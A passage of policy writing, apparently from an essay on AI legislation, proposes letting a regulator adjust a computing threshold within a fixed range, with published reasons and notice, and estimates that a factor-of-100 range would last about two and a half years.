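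Legislators can limit all three risks by setting bounds on the power they grant. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a farm law that might let officials set price supports between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark. An AI law could likewise let a regulator move a computing threshold within a fixed range, require published reasons and a few months' notice, and send any larger change back to the legislature. The range would eventually become outdated too. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a range spanning a factor of 100 would last about two and a half years, roughly one term of Congress plus the time a new majority needs to pass a bill.
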